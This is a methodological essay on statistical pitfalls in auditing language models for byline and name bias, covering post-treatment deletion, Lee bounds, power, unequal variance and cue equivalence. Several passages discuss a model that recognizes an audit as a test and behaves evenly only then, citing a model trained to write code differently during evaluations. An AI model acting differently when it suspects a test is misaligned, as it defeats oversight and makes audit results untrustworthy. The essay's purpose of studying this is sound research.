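Neither the recognition rate nor the gap in recognized requests is easy to measure. Vohra and Ravikiran asked about disguised bundles in two ways and got recognition rates of 2% and 70%. If the observed gap is 0.08 and recognized requests show no gap, that range allows an unrecognized gap anywhere from 0.08 to 0.27. But the recognized gap may not be zero. At 60% recognition and the same observed gap, the unrecognized gap is 0.275 if the model overcorrects to −0.05 in recognized requests, and 0.125 if it keeps a gap of 0.05 in them. Dividing by 0.4, the unrecognized share, also multiplies the standard error by 2.5.

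Running the audit at two levels of disguise gives a second equation. If a better disguise cuts recognition from 60% to 20% and the gap rises from 0.08 to 0.16, the only solution is a gap of 0.20 when the model doesn't recognize the test and zero when it does. This works only if the new disguise affects the gap through recognition alone, but realistic detail can also change the task. *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) cautions against a similar assumption in survey experiments, because the data can't verify it and the design generally can't guarantee it.

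### How deletion creates a false gap

Suppose an audit has 100 texts. Half score 0.8 and half score 0.4, regardless of the byline or whether the model recognizes the test. The model never recognizes a request as a test under byline A, but under byline B it does so for half of the texts that score 0.8.

| Requests analyzed | Strong texts | Weak texts | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byline A, all | 50 | 50 | 0.600 |
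| Byline B, all | 50 | 50 | 0.600 |
| Byline B, recognized requests deleted | 25 | 50 | 0.533 |

Deleting the recognized requests produces a gap of 0.067 in favor of byline A. The byline affected which requests remained, so the two averages no longer cover the same texts.

Equal recognition rates don't prevent this. If the model also recognizes half of the weak texts under byline A, the recognition rate is 25% for both bylines. Deleting the recognized texts leaves A with 50 strong and 25 weak texts and an average of 0.667, which doubles the false gap to 0.133. Aronow and colleagues prove the general point for attention and comprehension checks, where the two groups can fail equally often and still lose different kinds of people.

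Deleting the requests that a model recognized as tests is called conditioning on a post-treatment variable, meaning one that the treatment (here, the byline) may have affected. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, found the practice in 35 of 75 experimental articles from three leading political science journals. One of their examples is dropping participants who guess a study's purpose, which is similar to deleting recognized requests.

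They also used an experiment on source cues to show how badly it can mislead. Participants read about Allison Eid, a Colorado judge, and some also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. That information lowered willingness to keep her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. Among participants who considered her ideologically close to themselves, however, it seemed to raise willingness by 0.26 points. The endorsement had made Eid look more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading about it were already more conservative than those who felt close to her without reading about it.

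### Keeping every request, or whole pairs

Even when the model recognizes some requests as tests, the gap over all requests is still a valid estimate of the byline's average effect in the audit as run, including any influence of that recognition. An auditor should report this estimate first and treat estimates from a subset of requests as secondary.

A better subset keeps a text only if the model recognized it under neither byline. In the 100-text example, this leaves the same 25 strong and 50 weak texts under each byline, and the false gap disappears. *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* (Coppock, 2018) applied the same idea to an audit in which election officials received emails from people with Latino or non-Latino white names. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of the others, and the researchers also wanted to know whether the replies were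 equally friendly.

| Comparison | Difference in friendliness for Latino names |
|---|---|
| All replies received | −3.5 points |
| Pairs in which both officials replied | −5.6 points |
| All emails, with no reply counted as unfriendly | −6.1 points |

The pair comparison assumes that both officials would also have replied if the names had been swapped, which nobody can check. The pairs in an attribution audit are more closely matched because both requests contain the same text. But a model can recognize the test on one run and miss it on another, even when the requests are identical. If it tends to notice the test on the runs where it reads a text most critically, deleting those runs raises the average under whichever byline arouses more suspicion.

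Another option is to measure suspicion before the byline appears. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes why this is difficult with people. A question asked before the treatment can change how they respond to it, and the treatment can change their answer to a question asked afterwards. A model that keeps no memory between sessions avoids both problems, because the auditor can ask it about the unsigned request in a separate session, then analyze the texts that aroused little suspicion. The byline can't have influenced that selection. However, the method misses any suspicion that the byline itself causes.

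### Bounds on the unrecognized gap

Each request belongs to one of four groups: the model would recognize it as a test under neither byline, only under A, only under B, or under both. Sorting cases by what would happen under each treatment is called principal stratification. The unrecognized gap is well defined only for the first group, and the auditor can't tell exactly which requests belong to that group because each request carries only one byline.

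Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a way to calculate the highest and lowest effects consistent with the data. It requires that the treatment can push selection in only one direction. In an audit, this could mean that byline B sometimes triggers recognition that A would not, but never the reverse. The unrecognized requests under A then include some that the model would have recognized under B, and their share is

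share to trim = (share unrecognized under A − share unrecognized under B) / share unrecognized under A

In the first deletion example, the share to trim from A is (1 − 0.75) / 1 = 25%. Trimming A's highest-rated quarter leaves an average of 0.533, and trimming its lowest-rated quarter leaves 0.667. Subtracting B's average of 0.533 gives bounds of 0 and 0.133. The true gap of zero is at the lower bound, while simple deletion gave the midpoint of the range.

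Lee bounds can be narrow even when much of the data is missing, because the amount trimmed depends on the difference between the two groups' shares of missing data. Lee used the bounds to study how a US job training program affected wages, which exist only for people with jobs. After four years, the bounds ruled out effects below −3.7% or above 11.2%. Filling in the missing wages with extreme values instead gave a range from −75% to 80%.

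The one-direction assumption is doubtful for bylines, because which byline makes a text look like a test may depend on the position the text takes. An employers' association arguing for a higher minimum wage may look like a test, and so may a union arguing against it. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) allows the direction to vary with characteristics known in advance, so an auditor could calculate the bounds separately for each position and then combine them.

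Without an assumption about the direction of the byline's effect on recognition, the scores under both bylines need trimming. In the example where the model recognized 25% of the requests under each byline, deleting the recognized requests gave a false gap of 0.133, and the bounds run from 0 to 0.40. If the model recognizes 50% or more under each byline, there may be no requests that would go unrecognized under both, and the bounds then include every gap possible on the scale. This applies to the mixture example, where recognition is 60%.

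### Why six texts are still six texts

Repeating requests, as Popov did with four documents, adds no information about other texts. To calculate how much this limits an audit, let τ be the standard deviation of the true source gap from one text to another, and σ the standard deviation of repeated ratings of one text under one byline. With *n* texts and *K* requests per text and byline,

variance of the average gap = (τ² + 2σ² / K) / n

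Repeating requests on the same texts shrinks only the second term. Suppose τ is 0.08 and σ is 0.10. Six texts with 500 requests per byline require 6,000 requests and give a standard error of 0.033, while sixty texts with 10 requests per byline require only 1,200 requests and give a standard error of 0.012. An auditor who treated the 6,000 ratings in the first design as independent would report a standard error of 0.0026, about 13 times too small.

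Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, similarly divides variation in benchmark scores into variation across questions and variation across repeated answers. Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness in its output, just to reduce noise, because this can turn variation between repeated answers, which averages out over repeats, into variation between questions, which doesn't.

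*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* gives a formula for what repetition is worth. That 2025 study had models judge the same answers repeatedly, and found that ten judgments were worth between one and two independent ones. If ρ is the correlation between repeated judgments, *N* of them are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent judgments, which can never exceed 1/ρ. Source gaps usually fare better because subtraction removes the text's own quality. In the example, ρ for repeated gaps is τ² / (τ² + 2σ²), or 0.24, so 500 pairs of ratings on one text are worth about four pairs on different texts.

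The simplest correct analysis averages over the requests within each text to get one gap per text, then calculates the standard error from those gaps. If several texts share a topic or were adapted from one original, the auditor should group them too. On DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found that grouping by passage tripled the standard error.

A conclusion about kinds of source also needs many bylines of each kind. One union federation and one employers' association provide a single comparison between unions and employers, regardless of how many texts they sign. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the five names per group in *AgentFairBench*, their benchmark of hiring, lending and medical triage decisions, were too few to separate the effect of a name from the effect of the group. With many names of each kind, an auditor can fit a mixed-effects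 model, a regression that estimates variation between texts and between names separately.

Morla and colleagues test for an effect by shuffling the group labels within each profile and counting how often the shuffled data show a difference at least as large as the real one. This keeps the pairing and requires no assumption about the shape of the noise. With a small sample, however, the p-value cannot be very low. Six texts with two bylines each allow only 2⁶ = 64 arrangements, so even if all six gaps point the same way, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031.

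### Choosing the number of texts

To have a 90% chance of detecting an average gap of Δ at the 5% significance level, an auditor needs about

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × (τ² + 2σ² / K) / Δ²

texts. The table uses the same invented values of τ and σ and a target gap of 0.03.

| Requests per text and byline | Texts needed | Total requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 308 | 616 |
| 3 | 153 | 918 |
| 10 | 98 | 1,960 |
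| 100 | 77 | 15,400 |

The audit needs at least 75 texts, however many times each request is repeated. If texts are easy to obtain, one request per byline is most efficient, but it doesn't measure the noise between identical requests. Morla and colleagues recommend 36 profiles with three repetitions over 50 with two, because the cost is almost the same and the third repetition measures that noise better. Their calculation assumes that a name's effect is the same for every profile, so it would be too optimistic for bylines whose effect depends on the text.

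Recognition further increases the number of texts needed. If the model recognizes the test in 60% of requests and rates the bylines equally in those, a gap of 0.03 in the remaining requests averages out to 0.012 across all of them. The variation in gaps between texts shrinks in the same proportion, but the noise between requests doesn't, so at 10 requests per text and byline, the number of texts needed rises from 98 to about 220.

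### Correcting for many comparisons

An audit with six bylines has 15 pairs to compare. If no source has any effect, 15 independent tests at the 5% level have a 54% chance of producing at least one false finding. Two common corrections are Holm's method, which limits the chance of any false finding, and the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. With five p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.30, two findings remain significant under Holm's method and four under Benjamini–Hochberg.

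Either correction has to cover every comparison made, and the auditor should finalize the list of comparisons in advance. Morla and colleagues changed their list after noticing that some of their tests reused the same data. They reported that four results survived correction under the new list and that six would have survived under the original one.

Reporting only the widest gap also ignores the other comparisons. Even when all the variation is random and normally distributed, the range from the highest to the lowest of six averages is about 2.25 times the typical difference between two. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues compared a six-group range with the difference between two repeated runs, found a ratio of about 2.4, and interpreted it as substantial disparity.

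### Supporting a null result

A gap that isn't statistically significant may be small, or the audit may be too weak to detect it. An equivalence test distinguishes the two. The auditor chooses the smallest gap that would matter before collecting data. Afterward, the auditor checks whether the entire 90% confidence interval is less than that far from zero in either direction. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

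Suppose the margin is 0.03 and the observed gap is 0.004. With 98 texts and 10 requests per byline, the standard error is 0.0093 and the interval runs from −0.011 to 0.019. This rules out a gap as large as the margin, so it is evidence that the gap is small. With 12 texts, the interval for the same gap runs from −0.040 to 0.048. Neither result is significant, but the second is not evidence of a small gap because its interval extends past the margin.

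To check that the analysis would have found a real gap, the auditor plants one by adding 0.03 to every rating under the union's name. The rerun analysis should now give an estimate of 0.034, with a 95% interval of about 0.016 to 0.052. A wrong result would suggest a fault such as mismatched bylines or lost requests. The planted gap should be about as small as the gaps in dispute, because detecting a huge gap doesn't show that the analysis can detect a small one. Morla and colleagues also test their software with two simulated decision-makers, one that deducts 25 points for names in one group and one that ignores names.

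A placebo condition checks for the opposite error. The auditor might compare pairs of invented union federations that the model has no reason to treat differently. Of 20 independent comparisons, about one should be significant at the 5% level. Five or more significant results would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time and would suggest that the standard errors are too small or that the names aren't as interchangeable as they seemed.

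None of these checks detects a model that rates evenly because it recognizes the test. A disparity added to the ratings afterwards remains even if the model recognized every request. Testing whether the audit can detect this behavior would require a model known to favor one source except when it suspects a test, like the model that Hua and colleagues trained to write code differently during evaluations.

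Recognition also weakens the equivalence result. The 98-text audit limits the observed gap to 0.019, but if the model showed no gap in the 60% of requests it recognized, the gap in the other 40% could be as large as 0.019 / 0.4 = 0.048, well outside the equivalence margin. To rule out a gap of 0.03 in the unrecognized requests, the interval for the observed gap would then have to stay within 0.012 of zero.

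## How unequal variance can produce false gaps in matched pairs

Even with enough texts and a model that doesn't recognize the test, an auditor can mistake the cause of a gap in the model's decisions. Matching makes the visible parts of two applications equal, but the model also estimates what they leave out, and may treat that part as more variable in one group. If the model must then answer yes or no, it can give the groups different answers even though its average estimate is the same for both.

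The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised this objection to hiring audits in 1993. In *Detecting Discrimination*, Heckman (1998) concluded that an audit can show discrimination where there is none or hide real discrimination. The objection holds even when the two applicants differ only in name, so it applies to written applications as well as trained testers.

### A worked example

Suppose employers call back every applicant they judge to be above a certain bar. Each employer adds a guess about the applicant's unseen qualities to the written record. The guesses follow a normal distribution centered on zero for both groups, but their standard deviation is 1 for group A and 1.25 for group B. The share of employers who call back is

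pass rate = Φ((record − bar) / σ)

where σ is the standard deviation and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| | Bar 1.5 units above the record | Bar 0.5 units below the record |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6.7% | 69.1% |
| Group B | 11.5% | 65.5% |
| Group B with a penalty of 0.375 | 6.7% | 54.0% |

Unusually favorable and unusually unfavorable guesses are both more common for group B. When the bar is far above the record, only an unusually favorable guess leads to a callback, so group B gets more callbacks. When the bar is below the record, only an unfavorable guess leads to a rejection, so group B gets more rejections. The gap changes from 4.8 points in B's favor to 3.6 points against it, although no employer prefers either group. If the bar were exactly at the record, both groups would pass half the time.

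The last row shows how the same mechanism can hide a preference. Here employers subtract 0.375 from every applicant in group B. With the high bar, the penalty exactly offsets B's advantage from the wider spread of guesses, and the audit finds no gap. With the low bar, it finds a gap of 15 points.

Heckman (2018) reproduces the original argument in lecture slides of the same title, along with results from three sets of paired hiring audits. In Washington, only the white tester got a job in 19.1% of 241 audits, and only the Black tester did in 5.8%. In Denver, the figures were 4.8% and 8.3% of 145 audits. Heckman argued that differences like these might depend on how strong the researchers made the testers' qualifications, which studies rarely reported. This is possible, but nobody had measured whether employers' guesses varied more for one group.

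### Neumark's correction

Neumark's 2012 paper *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* proposed a way to separate a preference from unequal variance. The applications must differ in some qualification that affects callbacks, such as experience. The key assumption is that this qualification adds the same amount to perceived quality in both groups. If it still has a weaker effect on one group's callbacks, the guesses about that group must vary more.

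The method needs only the pass rates in the table. Converting each one to a z-score, the value inside Φ, gives −1.5 and 0.5 for group A and, without the penalty, −1.2 and 0.4 for group B. Improving the record by two units therefore raises A's z-score by 2 but B's by only 1.6. The ratio of these rises, 2 / 1.6 = 1.25, is the ratio of the standard deviations. Multiplying B's z-scores by 1.25 gives −1.5 and 0.5, the same as A's, so there is no preference.

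With the penalty, B's z-scores are −1.5 and 0.1. They also rise by 1.6, so the ratio is again 1.25. Rescaling gives −1.875 and 0.125. Each is 0.375 below A's, so rescaling recovers the penalty that the audit with the high bar did not detect.

For real data, Neumark uses a heteroskedastic probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that allows the variance to differ between groups. The model assumes that the unseen part follows a normal distribution. Researchers can partly test the key assumption if the applications vary in several qualifications, because each qualification should imply the same ratio of standard deviations.

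This test may not reveal one weakness of the method. R-bloggers' *The Problem with Testing for Heteroskedasticity in Probit Models* explains that the regression assumes a straight-line effect for each qualification and treats departures from that line as unequal variance. If a fifth year of experience matters less than the first, for example, the regression could wrongly show a difference in variance.

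The qualifications also need to have a strong effect. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, better résumés raised callbacks for Black names by only half a percentage point, so a ratio based on that difference alone would be very imprecise. Neumark instead used many separate résumé characteristics.

### What the correction did to earlier findings

In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, the correction strengthened the evidence of discrimination. The uncorrected gap was 3.0 percentage points, but Neumark attributed 5.4 to 8.6 points to employers' valuation of the applicants, depending on the sample and controls. The estimated standard deviation was 15% to 37% larger for Black names, although none of the differences was statistically significant.

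In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (2019), Neumark and Rich applied the correction to ten studies, including Bertrand and Mullainathan's. All 13 original hiring estimates showed significant discrimination, but only six still did after the correction. The table shows five of the 13, with gaps in percentage points.

| Group and country | Original gap | Corrected gap | Ratio of standard deviations |
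|---|---|---|---|
| Black names, United States | −3.0 | −7.0 | 1.26 |
| Middle Eastern, Sweden | −9.5 | −10.2 | 1.03 |
| Pakistani, Canada | −7.3 | −7.6 | 0.97 |
| Turkish, Belgium | −8.2 | +4.4 | 0.49 |
| Malay, Malaysia | −15.2 | +24.4 | 0.11 |

The count of six out of 13 makes the original findings look weaker than they are. The Pakistani estimate hardly changed but lost significance because its standard error rose from 0.9 to 7.8 points. The Malaysian result is hard to believe because it implies that employers' guesses about Malay applicants varied only about a ninth as much as their guesses about Chinese applicants. This may mean the model's assumptions failed, even though the data passed the test of equal ratios.

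All seven housing estimates remained significant. Neumark and Rich suggest that landlords mostly want to know whether a tenant can pay, which an application can show, while employers have to guess at much more.

### Whether the cause matters

One reply to Heckman is that an unequal pass rate is a problem whatever its cause. Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, define discrimination as any difference in an employer's callback probabilities by race. They point out that under US employment law, statistical discrimination, which relies on beliefs about a group, is as illegal as discrimination driven by racial animus.

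To Neumark's knowledge, the legal literature has not treated beliefs about variance as discriminatory. He considers the resulting gap an artifact of giving every applicant a similar record. Neumark and Rich add that the bias would disappear if the fictitious applicants were as varied as the real ones.

In the worked example, though, varied records shrink the gap but don't eliminate it. If real applicants' records follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centered 1.5 units below the bar, group A passes 14.4% of the time and group B 17.4%. The gap falls from 4.8 percentage points to 3.0, and would vanish only if the records were centered on the bar. In a selective setting, unequal variance can therefore affect real applicants as well as fictitious ones.

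*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) argues that unequal treatment is worth measuring in itself but isn't certain evidence of bias. An attribution audit can take the same approach. If a model accepts fewer manuscripts under one byline, the gap in acceptances measures the effect on their authors. A further test is needed to find out whether the model is biased against the source.

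### Bylines and unverified claims

A byline could plausibly change how uncertain a model is. Suppose a short report contains employment figures the model can't check. The model might treat the figures as roughly right if the byline names a national statistics office, but consider them either excellent original work or fabrications if it names an unknown blogger. The average judgment could be the same for both bylines, but a yes-or-no question about publishing the report could still produce a gap.

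Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, propose a model in which employers judge minority applicants less precisely. When the hiring bar is high, this noise lowers callbacks because employers have less reason to believe that a minority applicant clears it. In Heckman's model, by contrast, a high bar favors the more variable group. An auditor who knows only that a byline increases uncertainty therefore can't predict the direction of the gap.

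Discounting of this kind can affect numerical ratings too. Suppose a model starts from 0.50, its rating for an average text, and moves toward the rating the text seems to deserve, by 90% of the difference under a familiar byline and 60% under an unfamiliar one. A text that seems to deserve 0.80 gets 0.77 under the familiar byline and 0.68 under the unfamiliar one. A text that seems to deserve 0.20 gets 0.23 and 0.32. The source gap (familiar minus unfamiliar) is 0.09 for the first text and −0.09 for the second, which makes a source-by-content interaction of 0.18. This is as large as the interaction in the minimum-wage example, but the texts' positions did not cause it.

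Braun and colleagues' field experiment offers some support for the role of verifiable information. They sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 job advertisements and assigned credentials at random. In jobs with more routine requirements, a sales internship narrowed the callback gap between white men and other applicants by 4.1 points, and programming and data-analysis skills together narrowed it by 3.7. Neither credential narrowed the gap in jobs that depend more on subjective judgment. Job type wasn't randomly assigned, so another difference between the jobs could explain the contrast.

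Bylines may affect language models in either way, but no published test seems to have separated a change in a model's average judgment from a change in its uncertainty. The byline audits described earlier compare average ratings, choices or probabilities. In the informal code-review experiment, even meaningless names raised one model's probability of merging the code by 0.08, which might reflect greater uncertainty if that probability started well below 50%.

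### Decisions, ratings and token probabilities

Yes-or-no decisions are the most vulnerable to Heckman's objection. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applied McNemar's test to such decisions in an audit of résumé screening by fourteen models. It also checked its results with standard errors that account for repeated use of a job posting and with a correction for multiple comparisons. These methods guard against chance findings, but they can't rule out unequal variance as the cause of a gap. Unequal variance can produce a stable difference in pass rates, and a larger sample makes that false gap more statistically significant.

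Numerical ratings avoid the threshold. Neumark shows that if the outcome is continuous, such as a wage offer, the difference in averages doesn't depend on the variances. But a rating scale can still create a false gap if the model's judgments extend past either end. Suppose that a model's judgments of a text average 0.90 under two bylines, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.20, and that it reports anything above 1 as 1. The average ratings become 0.89 and 0.86, a false gap of 0.03.

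Turning ratings into decisions reintroduces a threshold, which can create a gap between bylines with the same average rating. For example, a model might always rate a text 4 out of 5 under one byline, but under another rate it 3 in 25% of requests, 4 in 50% and 5 in 25%. The average is 4 under both. If passing requires a 5, the text never passes under the first byline and passes 25% of the time under the second. If passing requires at least a 4, it always passes under the first and passes 75% of the time under the second.

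*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) found a similar reversal when GPT-3.5 rated 801 real applicants for teaching jobs. Black and Hispanic applicants got a 5 more often than white applicants, but white applicants got a 4 or higher more often. Unequal variance could explain this, but so could differences in the applicants' qualifications, and the estimates were imprecise. The researchers also compared matched applications that differed only in signals of race and gender, but they compared average ratings, so their results don't show whether the reversal would also occur in matched pairs.

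With some models, an auditor can read the probability of each possible next token, the unit of text that a model produces. Reading the probability of "yes" saves repeated requests, but it has the same problem as the share of "yes" answers because the two measure nearly the same thing. Converting the probability to log-odds doesn't fix this. In the worked example, group B's log-odds are 0.60 higher than A's with the high bar and 0.16 lower with the low one. Token probabilities are more informative for ratings, because the probabilities of 1 through 5 give both the average and the spread. However, that spread describes the model's answers and may not match its uncertainty about the text.

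A forced choice between two texts offers some protection if the auditor swaps the labels, as Haverals and Martin did. Every comparison includes both labels, so even if one label makes judgments noisier, the total noise is the same after the swap. Noise therefore can't explain a difference between the results with correct labels and those with swapped labels.

### Checks with text quality and thresholds

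The easiest check is to apply several cutoffs to the ratings the auditor already has and see whether the gap in pass rates changes sign. If it does, and the average gap in ratings is near zero, unequal spread is a likely cause.

The auditor can also compare the spread directly by repeating each request. If ratings are roughly normal, the auditor needs about 210 per byline for a 90% chance of detecting a standard deviation that is 25% larger under one byline, at the 5% significance level. These ratings can come from different texts if the auditor first subtracts each text's own average under that byline. Equal spread would not rule out discounting, which can change the average without changing the spread.

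If the audit has to use yes-or-no decisions, the texts should range from clearly below the model's bar to clearly above it. A constant preference shifts the whole curve of pass rates against quality to one side. Unequal variance makes one curve flatter than the other, so they cross where both pass rates are 50%. A text's pass rate without a byline shows which side of the bar it is on, which Neumark thinks may be impossible to establish for employers. Texts that pass about half the time without a byline are the safest to use, because unequal variance has little effect on them and even a small preference is easy to detect.

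Neumark's model must be fitted to these decisions with care because its key assumption rules out the source-by-content interaction that many attribution audits are designed to detect. If a language model gives a national-security argument less weight when it comes from an anti-war group, a text's position can't be the qualification used to identify the variance. Arithmetic errors or missing steps in the reasoning would be better choices, since they should lower a text's quality by a similar amount under any byline. Auditors should still check that they do, because a language model might excuse an error from a famous source.

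The auditor could also change the threshold in the instructions, asking the model to accept any competent manuscript in one version and only exceptional ones in another. If the gap reverses, a constant preference can't be the whole explanation. However, a stricter instruction may also change which qualities the model considers, so this check works best alongside one that varies the texts.

To test the role of unverified claims more directly, the auditor could split the requests under each byline in half. One half would get a note saying that an independent reviewer has checked the figures, and the other would get a neutral note of similar length. A gap that shrinks only with the first note would suggest that doubts about the figures contributed to it. That result wouldn't show whether the byline had changed the model's uncertainty about the figures or its average estimate of their accuracy,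 and the note could make the request look like a test.

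## What changing a name or byline actually changes

Even a gap that unequal variance can't explain shows only that the model responded to the changed words. A name that signals race may also suggest class or immigration status, and a new byline may suggest different expertise, a different motive or a forgery. To attribute the gap to any one of these, the auditor has to find out what else the change conveyed.

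### What else a name suggests

Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, counted 89 correspondence studies since 1970 that used names to signal race. The researchers had checked how people perceived the names in fewer than one in five of these studies. Gaddis then searched New York birth records for names that differed in class but not in race. For both DaQuan and Jabari, about 92% of the children with that name had Black mothers, but 13% of DaQuans' mothers had some college education, compared with 57% of Jabaris' mothers.

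In a survey of 7,881 people, respondents were less likely to recognize a name as Black if highly educated Black mothers gave it more often, as with Jalen and Nia. An auditor who picks such names to avoid suggesting poverty therefore also weakens the racial signal.

Names also suggest an age, because they go in and out of fashion, and sometimes an immigration status. *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?* (Landgrave and Weller, 2021) found that changing "Joe" to "Jose" before a Hispanic surname raised the share of people who thought the person was a noncitizen by 19 percentage points.

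Landgrave and Weller also emailed 4,460 state legislators under 12 names, asking for help with voter registration. Respondents to their survey were equally likely to think Jamal Gaines and Tyreke Brown were Black (85% for each), but 45% thought Gaines was working class, compared with 20% for Brown. For every additional 10% of respondents who thought a name was working class, the reply rate was about 2.9 percentage points lower. This pattern held within racial groups. But perceived class varied only across the 12 names, so the evidence is much weaker than 4,460 emails might suggest.

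Butler and Homola (2017), in *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names*, reached the opposite conclusion using 6,951 emails sent to legislators under 123 names. They looked up the income, education, housing and voting records of real people with those first names. Within each racial group, these characteristics didn't predict which names got replies. A name that suggests class doesn't distort an audit if the recipient ignores the suggestion. Bertrand and Mullainathan likewise found little evidence that employers were inferring class from names.

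The two legislator studies may conflict because Butler and Homola used records of actual people, while Landgrave and Weller asked what respondents assumed. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) argues that records are a poor guide to what people assume, because Americans often misjudge economic conditions.

Language models draw similar inferences from names. When Morla and colleagues asked models about the names in their benchmark, the models identified the intended race almost perfectly, and the social class they inferred varied with race. Morla and colleagues therefore interpret any gap as a response to everything a name suggests.

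### Information equivalence

Information equivalence is the requirement that a changed label alter beliefs about the tested attribute and nothing else relevant. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, define it formally. If *Z* is the version of the label and *B* is what a reader believes about the background, then for every reader

B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

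If this fails, the gap may have a different size from the effect of the tested attribute, or even the opposite sign.

Dafoe and colleagues showed 3,080 Americans a scenario about a country developing nuclear weapons and varied whether the country was a democracy. Respondents who read about a democracy also thought the country was richer, more likely to be mostly white and Christian, and more likely to be a US ally. These features go together in the real world, so readers who learn about one can reasonably think the others are more likely. A language model learns from text in which the same features occur together, so it should make much the same inferences.

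They tested three remedies:

- **Asking respondents to think abstractly.** This had little effect.
- **Stating background details.** Information about trade, alliances and military strength reduced the differences in those beliefs and closely related ones, but not in beliefs about religion or region.
- **Describing a chance event.** In this version, a gunman shoots the president of a fragile democracy. The president either survives and the democracy continues, or dies and the military takes over. This made most background beliefs much more similar between the two versions.

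Dafoe and colleagues call the third remedy an embedded natural experiment. It works because a reader who thinks chance decided the outcome has no reason to infer anything else from it. Its drawback is that the result applies only to countries where a single assassination could end democracy.

Background details can also make matters worse. If the scenario placed the country in the Middle East, the word "democracy" would be an even stronger clue to its religion than it is for the world as a whole. Details also don't always override what people infer from a name. When Crabtree and colleagues told respondents what degree a person had, respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower social class than people with white names, though the difference was much smaller for Ivy League degrees.

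Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, which are questions about background beliefs that should be the same in both versions. An auditor can ask a language model these questions in separate requests.

### Different cues for the same group

An audit that measures a model's response to race itself should get similar results however it signals race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice. They signaled the user's race to Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2 through a first name, an explicit label, an earlier conversation or, for Black users, African American Vernacular English. For each prompt, they calculated how much each cue changed the answer compared with no cue, then correlated these changes between cues.

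| Cues compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists, same race | 0.99 |
| Names and explicit labels, same race | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other cues, same race | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues, same race | 0.49 |
| Black and white versions of the same cue | 0.98 |

The kind of cue mattered more than the race it signaled. Part of this may be due to formatting, because names and explicit labels both appeared in a line presented as the model's memory of the user, and that line could change the answers whatever it said. All the changes are also measured against the same answers without a cue, so random variation in those answers raises every correlation.

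The choice of cue could also reverse the conclusion about bias. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The direction found with a single cue differed from the direction found with most cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that an audit with one cue would get the direction wrong that often, but this assumes that the majority of cues give the right direction.

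One reason for the inconsistency is that models often don't connect a cue with a race. When asked to infer the user's race, with "unknown" as an option, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 99.3% of explicit labels, but for only 9% to 36% of Black names, depending on the list, and under 2% of earlier conversations. Gaebler and colleagues changed names, pronouns and other hints throughout whole job applications, and found that models mostly identified the intended race over 90% of the time. An auditor should therefore check whether the model recognizes the cue in the audit's own prompts.

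A cue can also affect a model's answers without the model appearing to infer race. OLMo2-7B never identified the dialect's users as Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. The wording itself may have caused these gaps, since a prompt's reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations.

Indirect cues don't always reveal a bias that explicit labels hide. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) suspected that stating a patient's race might trigger caution that a name wouldn't. They tested both approaches in 24 configurations of 17 models, with two names per group in their original cases. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction, although the estimates were less precise for opioid decisions than for pain ratings.

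A source can be identified by its name, a description such as "a trade union", a web address or a characteristic writing style. An auditor who wants to draw a conclusion about unions should use several of these and report the result for each one separately.

### Whether race can be swapped

Researchers also disagree about what a name swap could measure even if information equivalence held. Nobody can randomly assign a person's race, and much of what researchers might hold constant, such as schooling, may itself depend on race.

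*Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) avoids this problem by studying perceived race. A perception begins at a definite moment, such as when an employer reads a name, so whatever was settled before then can't be a consequence of it. On this view, an auditor can estimate the effect of perceiving an applicant as Black, provided the model does perceive this. If perceiving the applicant as Black leads the model to assume that the applicant is poor, that assumption is part of the effect. If the name suggests poverty independently of race, as DaQuan might more than Jabari, the assumption is a confounder.

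Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a collection of elements that researchers can study separately. They propose two kinds of study, one that measures the effect of exposure to a racial cue and one that uses variation within a racial group to isolate a single element. An auditor who runs the first kind can draw a conclusion about the particular names used. A study of the second kind might compare Black names that differ in the class they suggest, although Gaddis's results show that such names may also differ in how clearly they signal race.

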